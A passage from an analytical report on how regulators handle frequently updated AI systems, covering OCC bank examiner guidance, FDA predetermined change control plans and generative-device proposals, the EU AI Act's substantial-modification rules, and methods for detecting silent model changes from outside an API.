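The OCC does not prescribe any of this, and its four factors can support opposite conclusions. One bank could argue that a fast-changing model needs more frequent testing, and another that a full validation is pointless because the model will change before the work is finished. An examiner would have to decide which response to the rate of change is reasonable, with no minimum sample or maximum interval to refer to.

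Adjusting independence is more surprising, since SR 11-7 generally expected validators to be independent. Under the new approach, the team that builds a low-risk tool could presumably do more of its own testing. This would free specialist validators for more dangerous systems, but the developers would also be judging whether their own tool is low-risk. A bank could reduce that problem by having its independent risk function assign the risk tier, even where that function does not run the tests.

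The four factors don't include the shortage of known correct answers. That shortage is probably the harder problem for the assistant, and changing the test schedule would not solve it.

### A payment agent and a drafting assistant

The OCC's framework also changes how a bank decides which systems deserve the most attention. It suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much authority the system has, and how closely people supervise it, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

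Suppose the bank has both. The agent pays suppliers when an invoice matches an order. The drafting assistant runs on a large language model and writes first versions of internal memos. Morrison Foerster lists factors that a bank could use to classify them, including reversibility, financial impact, autonomy and the scope of the system's permissions. A plausible classification looks like this:

| | Payment agent | Drafting assistant |
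|---|---|---|
| Technology | Fixed rules | Large language model |
| Same input, same output | Yes | Not always |
| Who acts on the output | The agent itself | An employee, after reading it |
| Can the bank undo a mistake? | Sometimes, if the money is still there | Usually, before anyone relies on the memo |
| Risk tier | High | Low |
| Suitable controls | Payment limits, approval of large payments, an off switch | Staff review, rules on confidential data |
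| After an update | Full retest before it goes live | A check of some sample drafts |

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human "in the loop" approves each output before it takes effect, as happens with the memos. A human "on the loop" instead watches the system act by itself and can intervene. The bank could let the agent make small payments with a human on the loop and require approval for large ones.

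Accuracy alone is a poor guide to risk, as some invented figures illustrate. The drafting assistant writes 10,000 memos a month and makes a mistake in one in 20, or 500. Staff catch 95 per cent of these, and the remaining 25 cost $50 each to put right, for a total of $1,250. The payment agent handles 50,000 invoices a month and gets one in 10,000 wrong. Those five wrong payments average $20,000, and the bank recovers half the money, so it loses $50,000. The agent's error rate is 500 times lower than the assistant's, but its errors cost the bank 40 times as much.

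These are still average losses, and the OCC wants examiners to consider rare harmful events as well. Suppose one payment in a million also goes badly wrong and costs $10 million. At 50,000 payments a month, this would happen about once every 20 months. In about 95 per cent of months it wouldn't happen, and a report on the agent's average performance would look excellent. Yet the expected loss from such payments is $500,000 a month, ten times the loss from ordinary mistakes.

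Sampling won't help much here. If staff check 300 random payments a month, they have only a 3 per cent chance of finding even one of the ordinary mistakes, let alone the catastrophic one. For such events, restricting what the agent may do is more useful than measuring its usual behaviour more accurately. A rule that a second person must approve every payment above $100,000 would be far more effective than sampling, because it limits the loss without anyone having to estimate how often the fault occurs.

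The example also shows that how dangerous a system is and how well the old methods suit it are separate questions. The payment agent is the riskier of the two, but traditional validation suits it very well because it follows fixed rules, and the bank can test a fixed version and control every change. The old methods suit the drafting assistant badly, but this matters less because its mistakes do less harm. A generative agent that can move money is the difficult case because it needs the strongest validation, yet validation results are least conclusive for that kind of system.

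The customer assistant falls between the two. It can't move money, but customers may act on its answers before anyone at the bank has read them. If the bank later lets it refund fees, its risk tier should rise even though the model has not changed. Under the OCC's approach, a bank may reassess a system before deployment and after a material change, and permission to refund fees would clearly be a material change. An unannounced update by the provider might be one too, but, as under SR 11-7, the bank would first have to notice it.

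### No separate category for AI

The OCC believes AI can create or increase risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a risk category of its own. Banks also don't need a separate statement of how much AI risk the board is willing to accept (a "risk appetite").

Using existing teams is practical because a new AI department would have to learn work they already do. If the assistant misstates a fee, the bank may have broken consumer protection rules, and its compliance staff already know how to handle that. If the payment agent sends money to the wrong account, the operations team already has a procedure for getting it back.

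However, the problem can also go unnoticed when responsibility is split between departments. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, warned in a letter to the Financial Stability Board that agents outside the American guidance could end up with no clear owner, because each department sees one component and none is accountable for the whole. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the concern is reasonable. If a fault at the provider made 1 per cent of the assistant's answers worse, the technology team would see that the service was running, the model risk team would see an approved version, and the compliance team would see a few more complaints than usual. Each could conclude that nothing was wrong.

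The framework's governance component partly addresses this, since a bank may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. The owner would need to see all three departments' information and have enough authority to suspend the assistant, so merely entering a name in the bank's inventory won't solve the problem.

### How much the framework can achieve

The November framework is a resource for the OCC's own examiners, who supervise national banks but not the many banks that other agencies examine. It sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly.

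Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank that knows what its examiner may ask will probably prepare answers. But examiners also need to be able to act on a bad answer, and that has become harder. In August the OCC and FDIC adopted new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the standards as moving attention from process and documentation to material financial risks.

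The new limits on examiners could weaken oversight of AI in particular. Suppose an examiner finds that the bank never retested its assistant after the provider's April update. If no customer has complained and the bank has lost no money, the missing test looks like a gap in process, even though testing is supposed to happen before losses occur. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop the limits, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The limits might also help if examiners spend less time on incomplete files for drafting tools and more on agents that can make payments. Which effect is larger will depend on whether examiners count an untested but important system as a material financial risk.

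### What the exclusion means

Commentators read the April exclusion in different ways. One view is that the agencies conceded that the old method fails. The American Banker opinion article that quotes the footnote argues that traditional validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for these tools because vendors update them continuously, their inputs shift as threats change, and employees keep finding new uses for them. The article describes the flexibility of SR 26-2 as an honest recognition of this. It adds that slow validation is also risky, since a bank that can't approve defensive AI in time will face attackers who don't have to wait for approval.

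The point about cost is good, but the agencies' choices don't support the rest of the argument very well. The article argues that validation no longer suits fraud detection models, among other tools, because their pattern recognition adapts to new threats. Yet the April guidance still applies to fraud detection models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the agencies did not see changing behaviour alone as a reason to abandon the established principles. The article also says that a bank cannot "fully validate" such a model, but SR 11-7 never said that a bank could know any model completely.

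A second view is that the exclusion is only a delay. The newsletter article *The Diligence Wall* calls it a temporary holding pattern and advises banks to build controls that would meet a future standard similar to model risk management. It argues that banks that treat agents purely as a matter of vendor management will have to validate them again later. The promised request for information supports this view, as does the November framework, in which the OCC titles the relevant component "Model Risk Management Extensions". The weakness of this view is that nobody knows how long the delay will last. Banks are deploying agents now, and a standard that arrives in two or three years won't have governed those built before then.

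Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though the federal guidance stopped short of rules on AI. Six weeks after he wrote this in September, the OCC took a compatible position when it told examiners to add AI-specific considerations to their existing practices. But these tools are useful only if examiners can detect a problem and require the bank to fix it, and neither is certain when an unannounced update causes small, scattered errors.

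The American Banker article that mentions the Government Accountability Office takes a middle position. It argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit, because applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, but that they took a risk by not replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI and who challenges the results. The article adds that since January insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard liability policies, so a bank may have to bear more of the cost if its AI gives wrong answers.

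The evidence best supports the interpretation that this is a delay. When the OCC returned to the subject in November, it kept the inventory, validation, monitoring and audit, and made their timing and intensity flexible. It would be unlikely to do that if it believed the method had failed. But the agencies have not committed to restoring anything like the old expectations, and both the April guidance and the August standards point towards lighter supervision, so the delay could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

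### Britain and Canada

Other supervisors did not exclude this technology from their rules. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on model risk management, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from models that perform poorly.

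The important difference is that SS1/23's definition of a model allows qualitative as well as quantitative output, so an assistant that answers in sentences very probably counts as a model. A British bank covered by SS1/23 would have to put the assistant in its inventory, classify its risk and arrange independent validation.

Canada went further by explicitly including AI. Guideline E-23, published by its Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions in September 2025, defines models to include AI and machine learning methods and applies to insurers as well as banks. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, giving institutions more than a year and a half to prepare. Many of the language models they use today will not remain available for that long.

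The comparison suggests that the American agencies didn't have to leave generative AI out of their rules on models. Two experienced supervisors thought broad principles could cover it, partly because principles such as independent validation don't specify a particular test. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the principles work in practice, since many firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey reported no ongoing monitoring of their AI. SS1/23 doesn't cover all of those firms, however. A better test would compare how quickly British and American banks noticed the same faulty update from the same provider.

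## Approving changes in advance in medical device and EU product law

Bank supervisors have mostly responded to frequent change by letting banks adjust how often and how thoroughly they test. American device law and the EU AI Act instead let a manufacturer describe the changes it expects to make later when it first seeks approval, and the approval then covers those changes as well as the product. The manufacturer still has to test each change before releasing it, so the method works only for changes it can foresee and control.

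### What goes into a change control plan

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same during use, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A company that wants to retrain its software every few months could therefore need a new submission for each significant change. The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer needs no new submission for changes consistent with it.

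The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency replaced with a new edition in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks that it fixes in advance.
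- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A plan can cover changes that software makes automatically and changes that staff make by hand. It covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, since manufacturers already handle smaller ones through their own quality systems. A competitor that later seeks clearance by comparing its product with the device must use the version the FDA originally reviewed. This stops small losses of quality from passing from one product to the next.

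The FDA wants a plan to list "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can test, rather than everything it might conceivably do. The agency is quoted in *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding of draft guidance for all devices. A plan also does not give blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

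### A retrained scan reader

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans, and a radiologist then reads every scan. The FDA has cleared it with a plan that lets the company retrain the same algorithm on additional scans twice a year. Under the protocol, the company must test each new version on 1,000 scans not used in training, 400 of which show a confirmed tumour. The new version must find at least 90 per cent of the tumours, raise no more false alarms than the cleared version, and be no more than three percentage points worse on any make of scanner. The impact assessment lists the risk that retraining on new scanners will make the software worse on old ones, so the protocol includes a separate check for each make.

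In March, the company retrains the algorithm on scans from a new machine. The cleared version finds 360 of the 400 tumours, while the new one finds 368 and passes the other checks. The company releases the new version, records the results and informs hospitals. It needs no new submission because the plan included both the change and the test.

In September, the company wants the software to dismiss scans that look normal so that no radiologist has to read them. The algorithm is the same as in March, but this is a major change in the intended use, because until now a radiologist could still find a tumour that the software missed. The plan does not cover this change, so the company must make a new submission.

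### An actual update to an image classifier

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, IMVARIA, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original product. The update was fairly large. The first version used only the scan, while the second adds another neural network and considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of this information is missing, the software uses the first version.

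*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

| | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it, correctly identified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

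The two versions disagreed on ten patients. The totals imply that the update corrected eight wrong answers and got two wrong that the earlier version had got right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11 per cent of the time. The study therefore doesn't establish that the update is better, but the plan required only that it not be much worse.

"Much worse" meant a drop of ten percentage points, which is a generous margin for software that finds 41 per cent of cases. With a large enough sample, a version that found almost a quarter fewer cases could have passed. Every version also had to meet the original minimum targets of correctly identifying more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease and more than 80 per cent of those without it. These fixed targets limit how much performance can be lost over a series of updates.

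Another weakness is that the same 300 patients had been used to support the original version's approval. IMVARIA kept them out of the training data, but a company that tests enough candidate versions on one group of patients will eventually find one that performs well on that group by chance. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the update on new patients. They value the method partly because it is much faster than a new clinical study for each revision. A plan could keep most of that speed while requiring some new cases each time.

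### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Use of predetermined change control plans seems to be growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. Their public summaries did not describe continuous performance monitoring or specify how much drift would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain this information, but a hospital can't check.

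Dabek and colleagues call the low numbers a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One possible reason is that manufacturers have to predict their changes before seeing how the device performs in hospitals. Many may also have little need for a plan, since most AI devices run narrow algorithms that change slowly. Whatever the reasons, regulators have much less experience with this method than its prominence in discussions of AI suggests.

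### Whether the FDA has cleared a language model

Reports conflict on whether any cleared device uses a language model. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that in June 2026 a small company announced that its diabetes app, UpDoc, was the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". But in September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI.

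The FDA's public database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), confirms that the agency cleared UpDoc, together with a change control plan, on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" through which patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, but it never mentions a language model. A separate program works out the insulin dose from rules the patient's doctor has set.

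The two accounts therefore conflict less than they appear to. The FDA cleared a dose calculator whose maker says it has a language model at the front, but the agency evidently does not count the product as a generative AI device. Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 earlier devices and counted two as generative, so the answer also depends on how "generative" is defined.

UpDoc's plan shows what regulators can approve in advance when the important part of a system is predictable. It allows changes to default settings, insulin products, dosing features, the app's appearance and data entry methods. Each update must pass every regression test, the dosing logic must stay deterministic, and data from a new source must match manual entries exactly.

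Requiring every test to pass makes sense for a calculator, but it could block a model with variable outputs because of one rare random failure, even if the model had not changed. The five categories also don't include replacing the language model. If the provider retired that model, UpDoc's maker would have to decide whether the replacement could significantly affect safety and so needed a new submission.

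Keeping the model away from the dose calculation removes much of the danger, but the conversation software could still record 150 when a patient says "115", and the calculator would then work out the correct dose for the wrong reading. In a summary that the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, the company says it did no clinical testing, although it did test whether patients and doctors could use the app safely.

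### A risk grid for generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on products that rely more heavily on generative models. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper contains 26 questions for the public, and comments closed on 19 October.

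The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. It runs from neutral information, such as a score for future heart disease, through advice that directs the patient to do something, to action under a clinician's supervision and finally to action without supervision. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy, gives some of the FDA's examples:

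| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the patient | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | How to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts without supervision | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A chatbot that only gives advice can therefore still be high-risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its place on the grid if the rest of the answer clearly tells the patient what to do. A conversation can also begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions, so the FDA would judge how a whole conversation is realistically likely to go. The OCC classifies AI in banks similarly.

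Manufacturers cannot yet use the grid to work out what they need to do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would require for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices.

### Testing the product as if it were a doctor

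Nobody can test every question that patients might ask a generative device. The FDA notes that medical boards also can't test doctors on every possible case, and instead license them after examinations and supervised practice. It suggests a similar process for devices, in two stages.

The first stage is benchmarking, which runs large sets of test cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten areas and would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, calculating doses correctly and performing equally well for different groups of patients. One area addresses variable outputs by checking whether answers stay consistent when the tester repeats a question, rewords it or changes the order of the information. Both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals count as errors, so a device that sends everyone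 to hospital would also do badly.

Clinical confirmation comes next, because good benchmark results may not carry over to real care. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Run the device on records of past patients.
2. Run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden from staff.
3. Let trained actors use it as if they were patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases.
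5. Carry out a prospective study, which in some cases would be a randomised trial.

Not every device would have to go as far as the last step.

The manufacturer would test the final product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the foundation model. This is sensible because the instructions, documents and filters around a model can change its answers as much as a new version does. A good score for the foundation model alone, even from a respected outside tester, would not be enough.

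The comparison with doctors is weakest for updates. A doctor's exam result remains useful evidence for years because the doctor is still the same person, but a device with a new foundation model is more like a different doctor practising under the first one's licence. The FDA partly allows for this. A manufacturer that modified its device would repeat the original benchmarks, and a change control plan could specify in advance which changes need only this repeat test.

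### When the model's developer makes the change

Many generative devices will use a foundation model from another company, which may update it without asking the device manufacturer. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the FDA recognises such updates could threaten safety and effectiveness. The agency asks what contracts and technical controls would let manufacturers detect and respond to them.

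A change control plan can solve this problem only if the manufacturer decides when the new model takes effect. If the provider lets the manufacturer keep the old version for 60 days, the manufacturer can run the tests in its plan and then switch. If the provider updates the model without notice, there is no time for those tests. A contract that guarantees fixed versions and advance notice would probably do more for safety here than a more detailed plan.

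The FDA also suggests that developers of foundation models could voluntarily give it a confidential "master file" covering a model's design, training data, test results and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Drug regulation similarly lets a capsule maker show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device manufacturer would still have to prove its own product safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

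The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are probably a small part of their business and bring extra obligations. A file would also go out of date with each release unless the developer updated it. Device manufacturers might have more success by refusing to buy from developers that don't offer a file, but a small manufacturer has little bargaining power.

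### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for more monitoring once patients are using it. The FDA lists three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for signs of worsening performance.

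Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost a young company more money than it has. Monitoring covers the versions and patients in actual use, for as long as the device is in use. Innolitics helps companies win FDA clearance, so it would benefit from a lighter process, but the argument has merit. In an earlier request for comments, the FDA made the related point that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*.

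The main objection to lighter testing before sale, with monitoring afterwards, is that patients bear the risk while the evidence is collected. Suppose a device gives seriously wrong advice in 5 of every 1,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 cases before sale would almost certainly reveal a failure. A test of 300 cases would find none 22 per cent of the time, and the device might then go on sale. If it has 20,000 conversations a month and clinicians review a random 300 of them, a monthly sample will first include a failure after 1.3 months on average. By then, about 130 conversations will have gone seriously wrong.

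A slower launch would reduce that harm considerably. If the manufacturer limited the device to 1,000 conversations a month at first and clinicians still reviewed 300, an average of about six serious errors would occur before reviewers found a failure. This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see and that someone then acts on it. The exchange makes least sense for functions with the most severe consequences, because monthly samples could miss a rare fatal error for years. These functions still need strong evidence and firm limits before sale.

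Another objection is that the FDA may lack the necessary powers, an issue the agency says the paper does not address. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, but the controls after sale may need new legal authority. Current quality rules require new checks when the design changes, but a generative device can get worse without any deliberate change by its manufacturer. If the FDA approved devices on less evidence and then could not require the monitoring meant to make up for it, patients would be less protected than they are now.

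Lenz also finds that the FDA does not discuss how manufacturers should derive pass marks for a device whose answers vary, even though they are supposed to set those marks before they test. Suppose a tester describes the same chest pain ten times. Nine of the device's answers are to call an ambulance, and one is to see a doctor tomorrow. A manufacturer could set a maximum rate for such errors, but it needs some basis for choosing 1 per cent rather than 5 or 0.1.

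The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician. If typical doctors give the wrong advice in 2 per cent of such cases, that rate is at least a starting point. But a faulty model can repeat its mistake with everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Digital Health Insights also questions how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability and whether it would satisfy patients.

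People outside the industry want more monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Her concerns support adding monitoring, but they don't imply that manufacturers should do less testing in return. The low quality of adverse event reports on existing AI devices is another reason to get a monitoring system working before relying on it.

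The FDA is already trying a version of the exchange in its TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorisation before sale. One participant offers behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Outside such pilots, change may be slow. Lenz recalls that the FDA has previously said later data could fill gaps in early evidence, but has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Covington notes that the agency's 2019 paper on AI led to an action plan in 2021 and to important guidance only years after that, although the FDA approved some change control plans as early as 2020. Policy on generative devices may similarly develop through individual approvals first.

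### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also lets a company plan changes in advance, though it defines the limits differently. It calls a change to a system already on the market a "substantial modification" if both of these are true:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its original conformity assessment.
- The change affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

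Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. That description must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements, so it resembles parts of the FDA's plan.

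The Act treats a tool that assesses whether people qualify for credit as high-risk, but it would not normally treat the bank's assistant that way. A bank that builds a credit tool on another company's language model is the tool's "provider" under the Act, because it develops the tool and puts it into use under its own name. If the bank plans updates to the tool's list of accepted income documents and describes how it will test each one, it can make them without a new assessment. Using the tool to set insurance premiums as well would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

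A weakness of the European version is that the bank would usually assess its own credit tool, including the planned changes, whereas the FDA reviews a medical device manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it. The Act also doesn't specify how precisely the provider must define the permitted changes, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. A bank might write "improvements to the underlying model" and treat every later update as planned. That would defeat the purpose of the exemption, but regulators have not yet had to decide how specific the definition must be.

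The definition does not require the provider to have made the change to the system. On a plain reading, an unplanned update by the language model's developer could therefore be a substantial modification of the bank's credit tool if it reduced the tool's accuracy enough to breach the requirements. The bank would then be using a tool that needed a new assessment, possibly without knowing it. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and that agreement would be a natural place to require notice of updates.

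A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it may take on the provider's duties, as datalawgy explains in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A small lender that replaced the language model inside a purchased credit tool, for example, might have to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

### Monitoring, incident reports and dates in Europe

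After releasing a high-risk system, the provider must follow a monitoring plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Banks can build this monitoring into the controls that financial law already requires of them. Deployers must also monitor the systems they use and tell the provider about risks.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach. For AI medical devices, the existing device rules still govern most incident reports.

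Like the American reports on device failures, incident reports can miss harm that is visible only across a group, as when a credit tool rejects good applicants of one ethnicity slightly more often than others. The duty to analyse performance over time is better suited to finding such harm, provided the bank compares groups and lawfully holds the data needed for the comparison.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report from the think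 tank CERRE, says the AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification help companies decide whether a system is high-risk but not how much they can change it.

Older systems may escape the rules for longer. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* describes an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market, as long as their design does not change significantly. It notes that the provisions still used 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, even though the rules start later. A bank that launched its credit tool before that date would have a reason to avoid significant improvements, because one could bring the tool under the full rules. Leaving the design alone would be the easiest way to keep the exemption, but the provider of the bank's language model may retire the version the design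 depends on.

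## Monitoring methods and how well they detect a change

Suppose the provider of the bank's language model announces that it will retire the current version in 60 days. The bank has to move its customer assistant to the successor, and it wants to find out before its customers do whether the answers get worse. Software engineers have a fairly standard series of controls for such a move:

| Control | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost | What the provider must supply |
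|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Accidental switches to another model | Changes to the servers behind the same name | Later improvements | A name that always means the same model |
| Regression test and release gate | Failures on known questions | Questions nobody wrote down | Writing and grading cases | The new version before the old one ends |
| Shadow deployment | Failures on current questions | Customers' reactions | A second model bill | Both versions at once |
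| Staged release | Large problems in real use | Rare failures | Worse answers for some customers | Both versions at once |
| Live sampling | Lasting declines, including silent ones | Rare failures | Experts' reading time | Nothing |
| Rollback | Harm that would have continued | Harm already done | A tested alternative | The old version, still running |

Live sampling is the only one that the bank can carry out entirely by itself.

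### Fixing the version

The bank starts by specifying a dated model version in its software and recording everything else that affects the answers. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) counts the prompts, tools, code and sampling settings as part of a version, along with the model. For the assistant, the record should also cover the fee documents it searches and any intermediary that passes on its requests. This takes little effort and prevents most accidental changes, but it can't stop the provider from altering the servers behind a fixed version name, as Anthropic's faults in August 2025 showed.

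Researchers have found cheap ways to detect such changes from outside the service. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over consecutive days and flagged only very large jumps. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year per service, while two methods that compare longer answers or test scores cost $146 and $332.

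Over more than four months, the researchers suspected 37 changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Few have any confirmation. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. They found no changes at OpenAI, where they watched 19 services for a combined 6.9 years. One of those services was the dated GPT-4o version that Liu later suspected of changing. By the rule of thumb for trials in which no events occur, finding no changes at OpenAI supports a rate below about 0.4 large changes per service per year, so a customer could still encounter one every two or three years.

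Many services don't reveal token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore look for very short prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words at temperature 0. A tiny change to the weights can make the model favor one of them. If an unchanged model picks each word half the time, three repeats of a prompt will all give the same word by chance one time in four. With five such prompts, the chance that this happens on all of them is about 1 in 1,000.

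Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days detected eight lasting changes. One matched a hosting company's public notice that it had redirected an old Mistral model's name to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for each of these inexpensive models. In laboratory tests, the method ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 90 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the next best method that used only outputs and cost the same.

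Both methods can detect a change but not show whether it matters, so the bank would use them to decide when to rerun its own tests. It may not be able to use either on the newest models, because some of them withhold token probabilities and reject a temperature of 0. At the default temperature, many prompts produce several different first words even when the model hasn't changed, so a near-tie is a much less sensitive signal. A provider could solve this by publishing an identifier that changes whenever the model or its serving software changes.

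### Comparing the versions case by case

The bank next runs its regression test of 300 questions on both versions. The old version fails 15 and the new one 19. The alarm level in the earlier release check was 22, so the new version would pass. But the totals hide changes in individual answers, as they did for GPT-4's medical questions:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 271 | 14 |
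| Old version fails | 10 | 5 |

The share of cases whose outcome changed is (14 + 10) / 300, or 8 per cent. Some of these would have changed if the bank had simply run the old version twice. Suppose the chance of passing a particular question is p for the old version and q for the new one. Two runs of the old version then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and one run of each version disagree with probability

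p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the bank runs each version twice, it can measure how often each version disagrees with itself and subtract the average of those two rates from the rate at which the versions disagree with each other. On average, the remainder equals the mean of (p − q)² across the questions, where p and q are the two versions' chances of passing a question. That mean is zero only if no question's chance of passing has changed. If the versions disagree with each other on 8 per cent of questions and each disagrees with itself on 3 per cent, the remainder is 5 per cent. One question in 20 could have switched between always passing and always failing, or the chance of passing could have changed by 50 percentage points on one question in five, for example from always passing to passing half the time.

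The bank needs to measure how often its own model's results change between repeated runs, because this varies widely between models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.4 per cent) changed between two runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changed results, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32.

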